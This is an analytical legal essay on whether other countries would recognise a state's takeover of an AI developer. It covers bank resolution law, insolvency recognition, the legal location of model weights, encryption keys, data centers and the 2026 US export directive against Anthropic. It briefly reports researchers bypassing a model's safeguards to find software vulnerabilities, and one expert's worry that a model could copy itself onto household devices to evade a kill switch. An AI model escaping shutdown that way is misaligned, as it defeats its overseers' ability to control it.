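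Lehmann (2016), in *Bail-in and Private International Law*, calls the Austrian conduct a striking example of abusive and discriminating resolution. That makes Heta an unusual case, and the Munich court might have been more willing to give effect to a fairer law. But the court would still have faced the question of whether Heta was a bank, and the same question would arise immediately for an AI developer.

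### Courts or regulators?

Lehmann, a German law professor, argues from these cases that soft law, meaning standards such as the Key Attributes that have no legal force, cannot make resolution effective across borders. A resolution authority's powers stop at the border, but the bank has contracts and assets under other countries' laws. When a creditor objects, a court decides, and an understanding between regulators does not bind it. Lehmann wants states to enact a common text, ideally a model law.

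Guo agrees that the rules are inadequate but explains why soft law is popular. States can fit a standard to their own legal systems and avoid years of treaty negotiation. Most large financial centers had also adopted resolution laws without a treaty requiring it, because protecting depositors and taxpayers was in their own interest. The same self-interest explains why progress on cross-border rules has been slower. Guo proposes ten principles for national law, including that states should not demand reciprocity, should interpret the stability and fiscal grounds for refusing recognition narrowly, and should not refuse merely because the two countries' laws differ.

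Regulators can act faster than courts. The Bank of England encourages foreign authorities to contact it before they act and to discuss recognition as part of ordinary resolution planning. A host authority that knows the plan can decide over a weekend. *The Legal and Practical Challenges Which Arise in Recognition of Third-Country Resolution* (Kelly and Daved, 2022), written by two of the Bank's lawyers, presents PrivatBank as a case study in such cooperation.

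Lehmann seems right that recognition needs a legal basis to hold up afterwards. The Bank of England could help Ukraine because Parliament had given it the power, and the Supreme Court deferred to Portugal because a directive required it to. Goodwill between officials can speed up the use of these powers but cannot replace them. Even a binding text does not guarantee recognition, however. One bound both Austria and Germany, but the Munich court held that Heta's case fell outside it.

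### A company that is not a bank

The rules for banks exclude an AI developer before any ground for refusing recognition is considered. Section 89H applies to a foreign firm that would count as a bank, building society, credit union or investment firm in Britain, or to its parent. The foreign state must be managing the firm's "failure or likely failure", and its action must have objectives and results broadly comparable to those of British resolution. A state that seized a profitable developer because its model was dangerous, or because the army needed it, would meet none of these conditions.

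The obstacles to foreign recognition of an AI developer's takeover are the kind of company and the reason for taking it over, not public ownership itself. Key Attribute 6.5 accepts temporary nationalization of a bank as a last resort, and PrivatBank was nationalized.

The Bank of England notes that the courts may be able to help when a foreign action is not comparable to a British resolution. For an ordinary company, the main route is the Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, which the UN trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in 1997. Dozens of states have enacted their own versions, including Britain and the United States, where it is Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code.

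Under the Model Law, the administrator of a foreign insolvency proceeding asks a local court to recognize it. If the proceeding is in the country where the company has its center of main interests, normally that of its registered office, recognition stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its local assets. The court can then give the foreign administrator control of those assets. For an ordinary company, this is the closest equivalent to the "rapid control" of Key Attribute 7.5. Recognition applies to one company at a time, so recognition for the parent does not by itself give the administrator control of a local subsidiary's data center.

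#### What counts as a foreign proceeding

A takeover of a developer would easily meet some of the Model Law's conditions. The proceeding can be administrative, and the "foreign court" can be a non-judicial authority with the power to supervise it. That authority must control the company's assets and affairs, which is the purpose of a takeover.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The proceeding must be collective, dealing with the creditors as a body and not with one claimant's demand. It must rest on a law relating to insolvency or, in the American version, the adjustment of debt. Its purpose must be reorganization or liquidation. A state's seizure of a solvent developer may not meet these conditions, because the state's purpose is to control the technology and the creditors may go on being paid as before.

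Courts disagree about whether a company has to be insolvent for its foreign winding-up to be recognized. In *In re Betcorp* (2009), a bankruptcy court in Nevada recognized the Australian winding-up of a solvent online gambling company. In *Re Sturgeon Central Asia Balanced Fund* (2020), the English High Court withdrew recognition from the winding-up of a solvent Bermudan fund, because it read the Model Law as meant for companies in financial distress. Even the American approach would probably not help a state that had seized a developer, because Betcorp's shareholders had voted to close it, and a liquidator was paying its debts and distributing what remained.

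Croatia offers a more promising precedent. In 2017, when the food and retail group Agrokor was running out of money, the Croatian parliament passed a law for companies important to the national economy, written with Agrokor in mind. A commissioner proposed by the government replaced the group's management. The Russian bank Sberbank, a large creditor, opposed recognition in London, but the English High Court recognized the Croatian process as a foreign proceeding in *Re Agrokor* (2017). A New York bankruptcy court later recognized it too, but Slovenia's Supreme Court refused to do so.

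So a state can write a special law to take over a company that is not a bank and still have the takeover recognized in two major financial centers. But Agrokor was in financial trouble, the law applied only to companies in that position, and the process ended in a settlement with creditors. A developer that had run out of money might fit this pattern, but a financially healthy one would not. A court would probably be suspicious if the home state had cut off the developer's income to make it insolvent.

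#### The public policy exception

A court may also refuse any step that would be "manifestly contrary" to its own country's public policy. The drafters added "manifestly" to keep the exception narrow, and a mere difference between two legal systems is not supposed to be enough. The exception could matter more than usual for an AI developer. Its owners could object that the home state had taken their property without paying, and the host government could object to a court order that gave a foreign army the model weights. A court would reach these objections only if the takeover had qualified as a foreign proceeding. Otherwise, it would apply its ordinary rules on foreign nationalizations.

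### The routes open to an AI developer

Existing insolvency and resolution law therefore gives states little or no basis for recognising another state's seizure of a solvent AI developer. Legislatures could change this. The EU and Britain have already extended their recognition rules from banks to central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. The EU's grounds for refusing recognition are almost the same for central counterparties as for banks. An equivalent law for AI developers would need grounds based on security instead of financial stability, and states would first have to agree on what counts as a legitimate reason for a takeover.

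A host government could still take support measures, though not under the bank statutes. It could use whatever powers it has over data centers, exports or foreign investment to help the home state achieve its aims. Nobody could compel it to do so, and its courts might ask whether the legislature intended those powers for this purpose.

Contractual recognition is the only route the home state and the developer could prepare now without new law in the host states. Under Key Attribute 11.7, a bank's important service contracts should not let the supplier terminate because of resolution, and should be easy to transfer to a bridge bank or a buyer. A developer could put similar terms into its contracts with cloud companies and landlords, and add a term requiring these suppliers to take instructions from a manager appointed by the home state. Banks accept such terms because their regulators insist,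 but a developer has little reason to volunteer for them. If the host government forbade a local cloud company to obey the new manager, the company would have to follow local law and break its contract.

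## What a takeover of an AI developer would have to reach

Resolution authorities usually take over a whole bank because they want to keep it running. A government worried about an AI developer may want much less, perhaps only to switch off a dangerous model or to get a copy for its own use. How far it has to reach into other countries depends on which of these it wants.

### From an order to stop to full nationalization

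A takeover action is a legal act by which a state gains control of a company, its shares or its assets without the owners' free consent. For an AI developer, it could take five forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. An order to stop. The government forbids the developer to train, release or run a model, and the owners keep everything else.
2. An installed supervisor. The government places someone inside the company who can overrule the managers. The Croatian commissioner at Agrokor had an extreme version of this power, since he replaced the managers altogether.
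3. Compelled transfer of weights. The developer has to give the government a working copy of a model, but may keep its own.
4. Acquisition of shares. The government becomes a part-owner, with whatever influence the company's voting rules attach to its shares.
5. Full nationalization. The government takes all the shares, or all the assets, and runs the business.

The ranking reflects how much of the company the state legally takes. Ranking by practical difficulty would give a different order, because a state may find it easier to get one copy of the weights than to make sure that nobody abroad is still running the model.

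The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also treats seizure as the far end of a range. It expects the United States to start with mandatory reporting and testing, then add conditions on the release of models, and then tie the developers' work closely to defense and intelligence agencies. Nationalization would become a serious option only if those steps disappointed the government or there was a crisis.

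### The proposals of 2026

Developers have asked for the weakest form. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested that the government should be able to block training and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He also wanted evaluators embedded in the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. An embedded evaluator would become an installed supervisor only if they could overrule the managers. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb its fixed costs.

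In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful models (Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*). The government had already come close to ordering a shutdown in June, when export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers (Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

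A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon early in the year raised the question of who should be able to use a model. Anthropic supported military use of Claude but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review argues that a government that depends on a model will not tolerate a supplier's veto for long. It expects officials to look for legal tools, possibly including the Defense Production Act of 1950. An executive order later in the year only set up a voluntary 30-day procedure for giving the government access to a model before its release.

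#### Public shareholdings

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the equity of every firm with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, through a one-time tax payable in stock. A government fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay each American more than $1,000 a year. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. Critics point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders praises, holds no more than 10 percent of any company.

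The shares would carry votes, and the government would get equal representation on each board (PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*). Half the equity still might not bring control. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If the government held half of the remaining votes, it would have about 25 percent of the total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. To gain control, a government would also need the founders' special share or a law that overrode its votes.

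President Trump was interested in a gentler version, in which companies would voluntarily give up shares. American officials held early talks about this with OpenAI and other developers, Reuters columnist Mike Dolan wrote in June. The government had already taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Trump later said he should have asked for more.

OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports small non-voting stakes, held in a separate public fund, so that citizens share in the profits. He also warns that a government that owns part of a developer may be reluctant to investigate it. A stake that a company offers freely is not a takeover action, although Kalash considers it one way nationalization begins. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions another possibility, a "golden share" that would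 let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.

#### Public ownership

Fewer people argued for full nationalization. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich owners should not control it. In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) replies that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, 2026) rejects both government control and ownership, and observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control.

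A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning. It also says a direct takeover would raise questions that nobody could settle quickly, including compensation, liability and constitutional law. Compensation alone would be a large obstacle. Head Topics puts Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion and the cost of requisitioning the riskiest developers in the trillions.

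By early December 2026, no government had nationalized a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable models). Ownership by the US government was still one of several options under discussion. According to the Axios article, there were no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight in September.

### Title and practical control

Title is the legal right to a thing, while practical control is the ability to operate it, for example by holding the passwords, keys or premises. A legislature can quickly give the state title to a company, at least within its own country, but practical control depends on machines and people, and some of them may be abroad.

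A company's official address is a poor guide to either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a Delaware corporation at 548 Market Street in San Francisco. According to Mint, the address is a mail drop that many startups use. The computers are elsewhere, and Anthropic rents much of its computing power. Mint reports $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with suppliers that include Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, which are presumably part of that total.

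Another supplier, SpaceX, is also a rival because its AI business, SpaceXAI, develops its own models. Anthropic rents capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and adds that either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The companies have since reached further agreements and amended some earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a new total of up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

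A government that nationalized Anthropic would therefore be renting the machines in Memphis from SpaceX. It would have to keep paying the rent, and it would have only the rights to the machines that the contract gives. If it nationalized SpaceXAI and its data centers instead, it would be renting the machines to Anthropic.

### Weights

Model weights are computer files, and a developer keeps many copies of them. It needs at least one in every data center where it runs the model for customers, and it will normally keep backups. A state that wants to use the model needs one complete copy, the key that decrypts it, and the software and enough chips to run it. To stop everyone else from using the model, the state has to control or destroy every copy. It could have a working copy within a day and still not know where the others are.

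A government may be unable to achieve the second aim even with the developer's full cooperation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told Head Topics that no technical measure can guarantee that a kill switch would work. He was especially worried about a model that copied itself onto internet-connected household devices, where it would no longer need a data center.

#### Where weights lie in law

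Courts often have to decide where a piece of property is located, which lawyers call its situs, before they can decide whose law determines who owns it. Unlike a building, whose situs is obvious, an AI model's weights have no settled situs.

A court could treat each copy of a model as located where the machine storing it is. This matches the physical facts and suits host states, whose courts and police can reach the machine. But one model would then be located in several countries at once, and a developer could change the governing law overnight by copying a file.

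A court could instead treat weights as located where their owner is domiciled. The English High Court took this approach to bitcoin in *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), although it did so at an early hearing with only one side present. Under this rule, every copy of the weights in the world would be in the developer's home state. The home state would welcome that result, and a host state that objected to the takeover would have the most reason to resist the rule.

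A third possibility is the place from which someone controls the weights, for example where the decryption keys are. This follows practical control most closely, but it gives no clear answer when people in two countries each hold part of a key.

English law also makes it hard to treat data as something a person can physically possess. In *Your Response v Datateam Business Media* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database tried to keep it until the publisher paid its fees. The Court of Appeal ruled that the traditional right to keep property until a bill is paid applies only to tangible things. A cloud company in London could therefore keep its own servers, but it would need another legal basis, such as its contract, to withhold the weights stored on them.

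#### Intellectual property

A developer could also rely on intellectual property. American and EU law both protect trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished weights fit this description well. Copyright in the weights is less certain, because an automatic training process sets them and American law requires a human author. The code around the weights is easier to protect, at least where people wrote it.

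These rights exist separately under each country's law. If the United States seized a developer's American rights, it would still have to persuade a British court that it had acquired the British ones. Winning would let it sue people who misused the weights in Britain, but would not give it a copy of them that it could run.

#### Encryption keys

Developers can encrypt stored weights so that a copy is useless without a key. They can also split the key so that people in two places must each supply a part. A state that seized such a disk would own it, and perhaps the weights, but could not use the model.

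Encryption protects the weights less while the model is running, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights. Someone with access to the machine may be able to copy the weights from its memory unless the hardware prevents it. The data center's operator therefore matters almost as much as the holder of the decryption key.

### Data centers

Several companies may have rights in the same data center. One may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may sell the computing time, while the developer has only a contract. The host state's property law governs the building and the machines, and its police can enter the building. But a foreign company may run the site, and its own government may be able to give it orders.

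In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens outside the United States. In 2024, they used an AI search tool to look for data centers, supercomputers and cloud projects in 193 countries, and ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. They took their data from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed all of it by hand. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries and tried to identify each one's operator, the company that ran the data center or provided its cloud services. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the researchers used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a rough measure of computing power.

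| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country itself (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

An earlier estimate from the market research firm Synergy puts 54 percent of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48 percent of the rest, the American government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

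The projects without a known operator make this figure very uncertain. Where Richardson and colleagues could identify an operator, American companies accounted for about 75 percent of the investment. If the unidentified projects followed the same pattern, the total would rise to about 88 percent. But there is little public information about data centers in China, and better data would probably lower the total. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the May 2025 American agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia on large AI data centers.

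Richardson and colleagues warn that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data center without controlling it. Several governments can have claims over the same data center, and the outcome depends on their power to enforce those claims, any agreements between them, and whether the company cooperates. Still, if an American company runs a data center in Norway, the US government can give orders to that company. Other home states are in a weaker position. The French government could take over a French developer and find that an American company operates the machines the developer relies on, even those in France.

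#### What the host can do

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) covers the same problem from the American side. It notes that data centers abroad may contain model weights as well as chips and training data. A host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. It could also use the data centers as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States could not easily move them elsewhere. These risks depend partly on whether an American or a foreign company runs the site and on what the machines are used for.

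The host may also be unable to protect the site. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A data center could become a more attractive target once a government has openly taken over the developer whose model runs there.

The Brookings paper sets out questions for nine months of further research and does not estimate how likely any of these risks are. Google, which sells cloud computing, funded the work through its charitable arm. But the point about host states' powers needs little evidence, since a state ordinarily has authority over buildings on its own territory.

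A state that took over a developer would need the operator to keep honoring the contract, the host country to allow it, and a steady supply of money and electricity to keep a foreign data center working. It might need only the operator's help to shut a model down.

### Staff

A takeover does not give the new owner title to the employees. The US Constitution forbids forced labor except as punishment for a crime, so engineers could resign the day after a nationalization. The new owner could enforce their duty to keep the company's secrets and could offer them more money. It would have less control over employees abroad, because they may have contracts with a local subsidiary under local employment law, and their own government might tell them not to cooperate.

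The Cairo Review argues that the risk of losing researchers restrains even China, where the government has far more power over private companies. A nationalized laboratory could fall behind if its best people left, even with all the computing power the state could provide. Lehman's administrators faced a milder version of this problem when staff left for Barclays and Nomura.

The number of employees who would leave probably depends on the purpose of the takeover. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees might welcome an order to stop, but a government that seized a model for military use could expect more resignations.

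AI may also reduce the number of people a state needs to keep. Mint, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. That figure is the company's own count and is little evidence of who made the important decisions. A state that used the models to replace engineers who left would have fewer people able to check the models' work. A few people, such as those who hold the encryption keys, would be hard to replace.

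### Subsidiaries

A developer's foreign subsidiary may employ the local staff, rent the offices, hold bank accounts and own some of the research. If a state nationalizes only the parent's assets, it gets the parent's shares in the subsidiary but not the subsidiary's property. It gets the shares only if the law of the subsidiary's country accepts the transfer.

Until the state uses those shares to replace the directors, the existing directors can refuse instructions that would breach their duties under local company law. So before taking over a developer, a state would want to know which company in the group owns the research, employs the key staff and has signed the contracts with customers.

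### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, modify and run a model on their own machines. A state that took over such a developer could not recall those copies. It could take the website down, stop later versions and acquire whatever rights the developer had kept under its license, but people who already had the files could go on using them. Most of these people would be beyond the reach of the home state's courts, and nobody would have a complete list of them.

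Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a state that takes over the company may be able to secure every copy, or at least most of them. After publication, nationalizing the company would give the state the staff, the computers and the unreleased models, but no way to withdraw the published one. The same applies if someone steals unpublished weights and posts them online, except that the thief's copies remain illegal in many countries.

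### An invented developer

Tamarack is a hypothetical AI developer spread across five countries. The parent is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. It owns all the shares in a research subsidiary in London and a sales subsidiary in Dublin.

Tamarack stores complete, encrypted copies of its weights on machines in Texas, Norway and the UAE. An American cloud company owns the machines in Texas, and its Norwegian subsidiary owns those in Norway. A company controlled by the Emirati government owns those in the UAE.

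Employees in San Francisco hold half of the decryption key, and employees of the London subsidiary hold the other half. A machine needs both halves each time it loads the model, which then stays in memory until the machine restarts. We assume the owners of the machines cannot copy the weights out of memory, although a determined government might find a way.

| State | Title it could take under its own law | Practical control it could gain | What it would still lack |
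|---|---|---|---|
| United States (home) | The parent, its shares and its American property | San Francisco offices and half of the key; machines in Texas; orders to the American cloud company | The London half of the key; physical access to the machines in Norway and the UAE |
| United Kingdom (host) | The London subsidiary and its property | London offices and half of the key | The other half of the key; any machine that stores the weights |
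| Ireland (host) | The Dublin subsidiary, with its customer contracts and bank accounts | The sales office, customer records and incoming payments | Weights, keys and machines |
| Norway (host) | The local machines and, if weights lie where a machine stores them, the local copy | The site and its electricity | Both halves of the key |
| United Arab Emirates (host) | The same as Norway, for its own site | The site, its electricity and the company that owns the machines | Both halves of the key |

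No state in the table can load the model on a new machine by itself. If the United States nationalized Tamarack and wanted to use the model, it would mainly need the half of the key held in London. The machines in Texas would keep running the model for a while, but after a restart they would need both halves. If the people in London refused to supply theirs, or the British government forbade it, the United States would have to extract the weights from a running machine or have the San Francisco staff train a replacement.

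London matters much less if the United States only wants to switch the model off. It could seize the machines in Texas, and the American cloud company could probably shut down those in Norway. Tamarack's engineers could normally send a shutdown command to the machines in the UAE, but the Emirati company could cut the site's outside connection and keep the model running.

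## Orders that work abroad because the parent company obeys

The American government could probably switch off Tamarack's model in Norway without asking Norway, because it can give orders to the American cloud company whose subsidiary owns the machines. International lawyers explain this by distinguishing jurisdiction to make rules from jurisdiction to enforce them. A state may make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they operate, and sometimes for foreigners whose conduct threatens its security or has effects in its territory. But it may not arrest people, search premises or seize property in another state without that state's consent, a principle that the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

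American police have no authority to enter a data center in Norway, but American law can punish an American company for keeping a model running there. The company has a strong reason to comply because its managers and most of its money are in the United States. Its managers already have practical control of the machines, so they can shut the model down without any action by Norwegian officials.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

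Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of partners for cyber defense. Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, the company received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

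The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

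Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain his reasons in the letter. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said the technique made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

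On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under restriction and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he ended the license requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

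By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this cooperation began before the dispute, so it is hard to know how much of it resulted from the order.

#### A doubtful order that worked

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and privately tells one company that it needs a license. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had never before used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

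The letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these provisions were enough to support the order. A user who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the model's weights or code, so there may be no export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department had no such power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

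Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, and strongest for the weights themselves. Whether or not the order was lawful, Anthropic obeyed it despite disagreeing with it, and it took full effect before any court could rule on it. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that such letters did not need other departments' approval. He also said that companies now knew the government had these tools.

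After the American government sent a letter to its chief executive, Anthropic withdrew two models from customers worldwide, including allies that had relied on them for cyber defense. No foreign court or government had to recognize the order, because Anthropic could carry it out from its own offices. But an order to stop is the weakest of the takeover actions, and the government gained no shares, no copy of the weights and no power to run the company. Nobody abroad tried to keep the models running, so the episode does not show what would happen if a host state resisted.

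### What American law can and cannot compel

Export controls mostly work by prohibition. They can stop a company from sending chips or model weights abroad, and they still apply when someone moves an American item from one foreign country to another. They cannot directly compel a developer to hand over its model or work for the government, although officials can ask for a lot in return for a license.

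The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Such an order could stop an American parent from paying its London subsidiary or selling it anything. However, the act exempts "informational materials", which the Harvard essay suggests may include a model's outputs. Freezing an asset also doesn't change who owns it, and the president can confiscate foreign property under the act only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under attack.

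The Defense Production Act comes closer to compelling work. The president can require American companies to accept government contracts and fulfill them before other work. A developer might have to give the military computing time that it had promised to customers. It is less clear whether the government could force the developer to supply a product it has never sold, such as a model without its usual restrictions. The act once allowed the government to requisition property, but those sections have expired. Priority orders do not bind foreign suppliers, so the Pentagon has made arrangements with allied governments, which encourage their own companies to fill American orders first.

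Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company must hand over customer data under its control, even from a server abroad, if investigators have a warrant or a similar order. In a criminal investigation, the government could probably use such an order to get the copy of Tamarack's weights in Norway, but the copy would be encrypted and the cloud company has no key. The act also doesn't give the government any right to run the business.

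A president who wanted to take ownership of the company would therefore need a new law or the owners' agreement. Congress could pass such a law, but the law would have to change who owns property in other countries, and the parent's managers would not settle that by obeying.

### Subsidiaries whose own courts refused

#### Fruehauf

In the 1960s, the American trailer maker Fruehauf owned most of a French company that had agreed to supply trailers and other equipment to the French truck maker Berliet. Berliet planned to export them to China, which was under an American embargo. US officials began to investigate, and Fruehauf told its French subsidiary to cancel the contract.

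Berliet refused to release the subsidiary from the contract. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40 percent of the subsidiary's exports, damages could have exceeded five million francs, and more than 600 French employees could have lost their jobs. The subsidiary's French directors, who were in the minority, went to the local commercial court. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and ordered the company to complete the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in 1965.

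Fruehauf kept its shares but lost practical control of the company. The court used French company law to protect a French business from its majority shareholder, and did not have to decide whether the American embargo was valid.

#### Sensor

The conflict returned on a larger scale in June 1982, when President Reagan was trying to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. He extended controls on oil and gas equipment to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees, which caused a crisis with European allies (Cogswell, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*). The European Community (1982) called for the sanctions to end.

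Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones to a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones detect ground vibrations and help oil companies search for deposits. Sensor argued that the embargo excused it from delivering the geophones, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*

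On 17 September 1982, the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The published report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the grounds on which the United States might have claimed authority: nationality, protecting its national interest, and effects on its territory. The court accepted none of them. Sensor was Dutch because it was a company under Dutch law, regardless of who owned it.

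*Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, concludes that Congress clearly meant export controls to cover foreign subsidiaries. Evidently, a company can be following a rule that is valid under US law and still have no defense before a court in The Hague.

#### The price of disobedience

The French government went further in the pipeline dispute and ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to ship compressors for the pipeline. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), which supported the American controls, describes this as a new strain on relations with Europe. The United States punished the subsidiary by banning American exports to it, and later narrowed the ban to oil and gas goods and technology. Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November.

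Host states won these disputes, but a subsidiary that depended on American supplies could suffer badly for obeying the host state. Fruehauf's French company could make trailers without help from Detroit, but an AI subsidiary would usually be even more dependent than Dresser's was. If a developer's local company sells access to a model that runs elsewhere, a court can order it to keep serving customers, but the company can't comply once its access to the model is cut off.

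### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. It gives a subsidiary a legal reason to refuse its parent's instructions, and the host state does not have to rely on a lawsuit like the one against Sensor.

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996, mainly in response to American sanctions on Cuba. Companies registered in the EU, including subsidiaries of American groups, may not comply with the foreign laws it lists. Companies can ask the European Commission for an exemption if refusing to comply would seriously damage their interests. They can also sue to recover losses caused by the listed laws, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws.

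In 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, the EU added more American sanctions on Iran to the list of laws covered by its blocking statute. The list did not include the general export regulations that Lutnick used in 2026, so the EU would have to add them before the statute could forbid a Dublin subsidiary from following a similar order.

Even a listed law may be hard to resist. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), a German telephone company had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank that was under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a judge could annul the termination, but had to consider whether annulment would cause the company disproportionate losses. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. An AI developer's subsidiary could also argue that its losses would be disproportionate.

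China's system depends more on official discretion. Rules that the commerce ministry issued in January 2021 require companies to report foreign restrictions that improperly stop them from doing normal business with companies in other countries. The ministry can then forbid them to comply. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, also forbids organizations to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue. The Chinese government can therefore respond to a new kind of American order without first amending a list.

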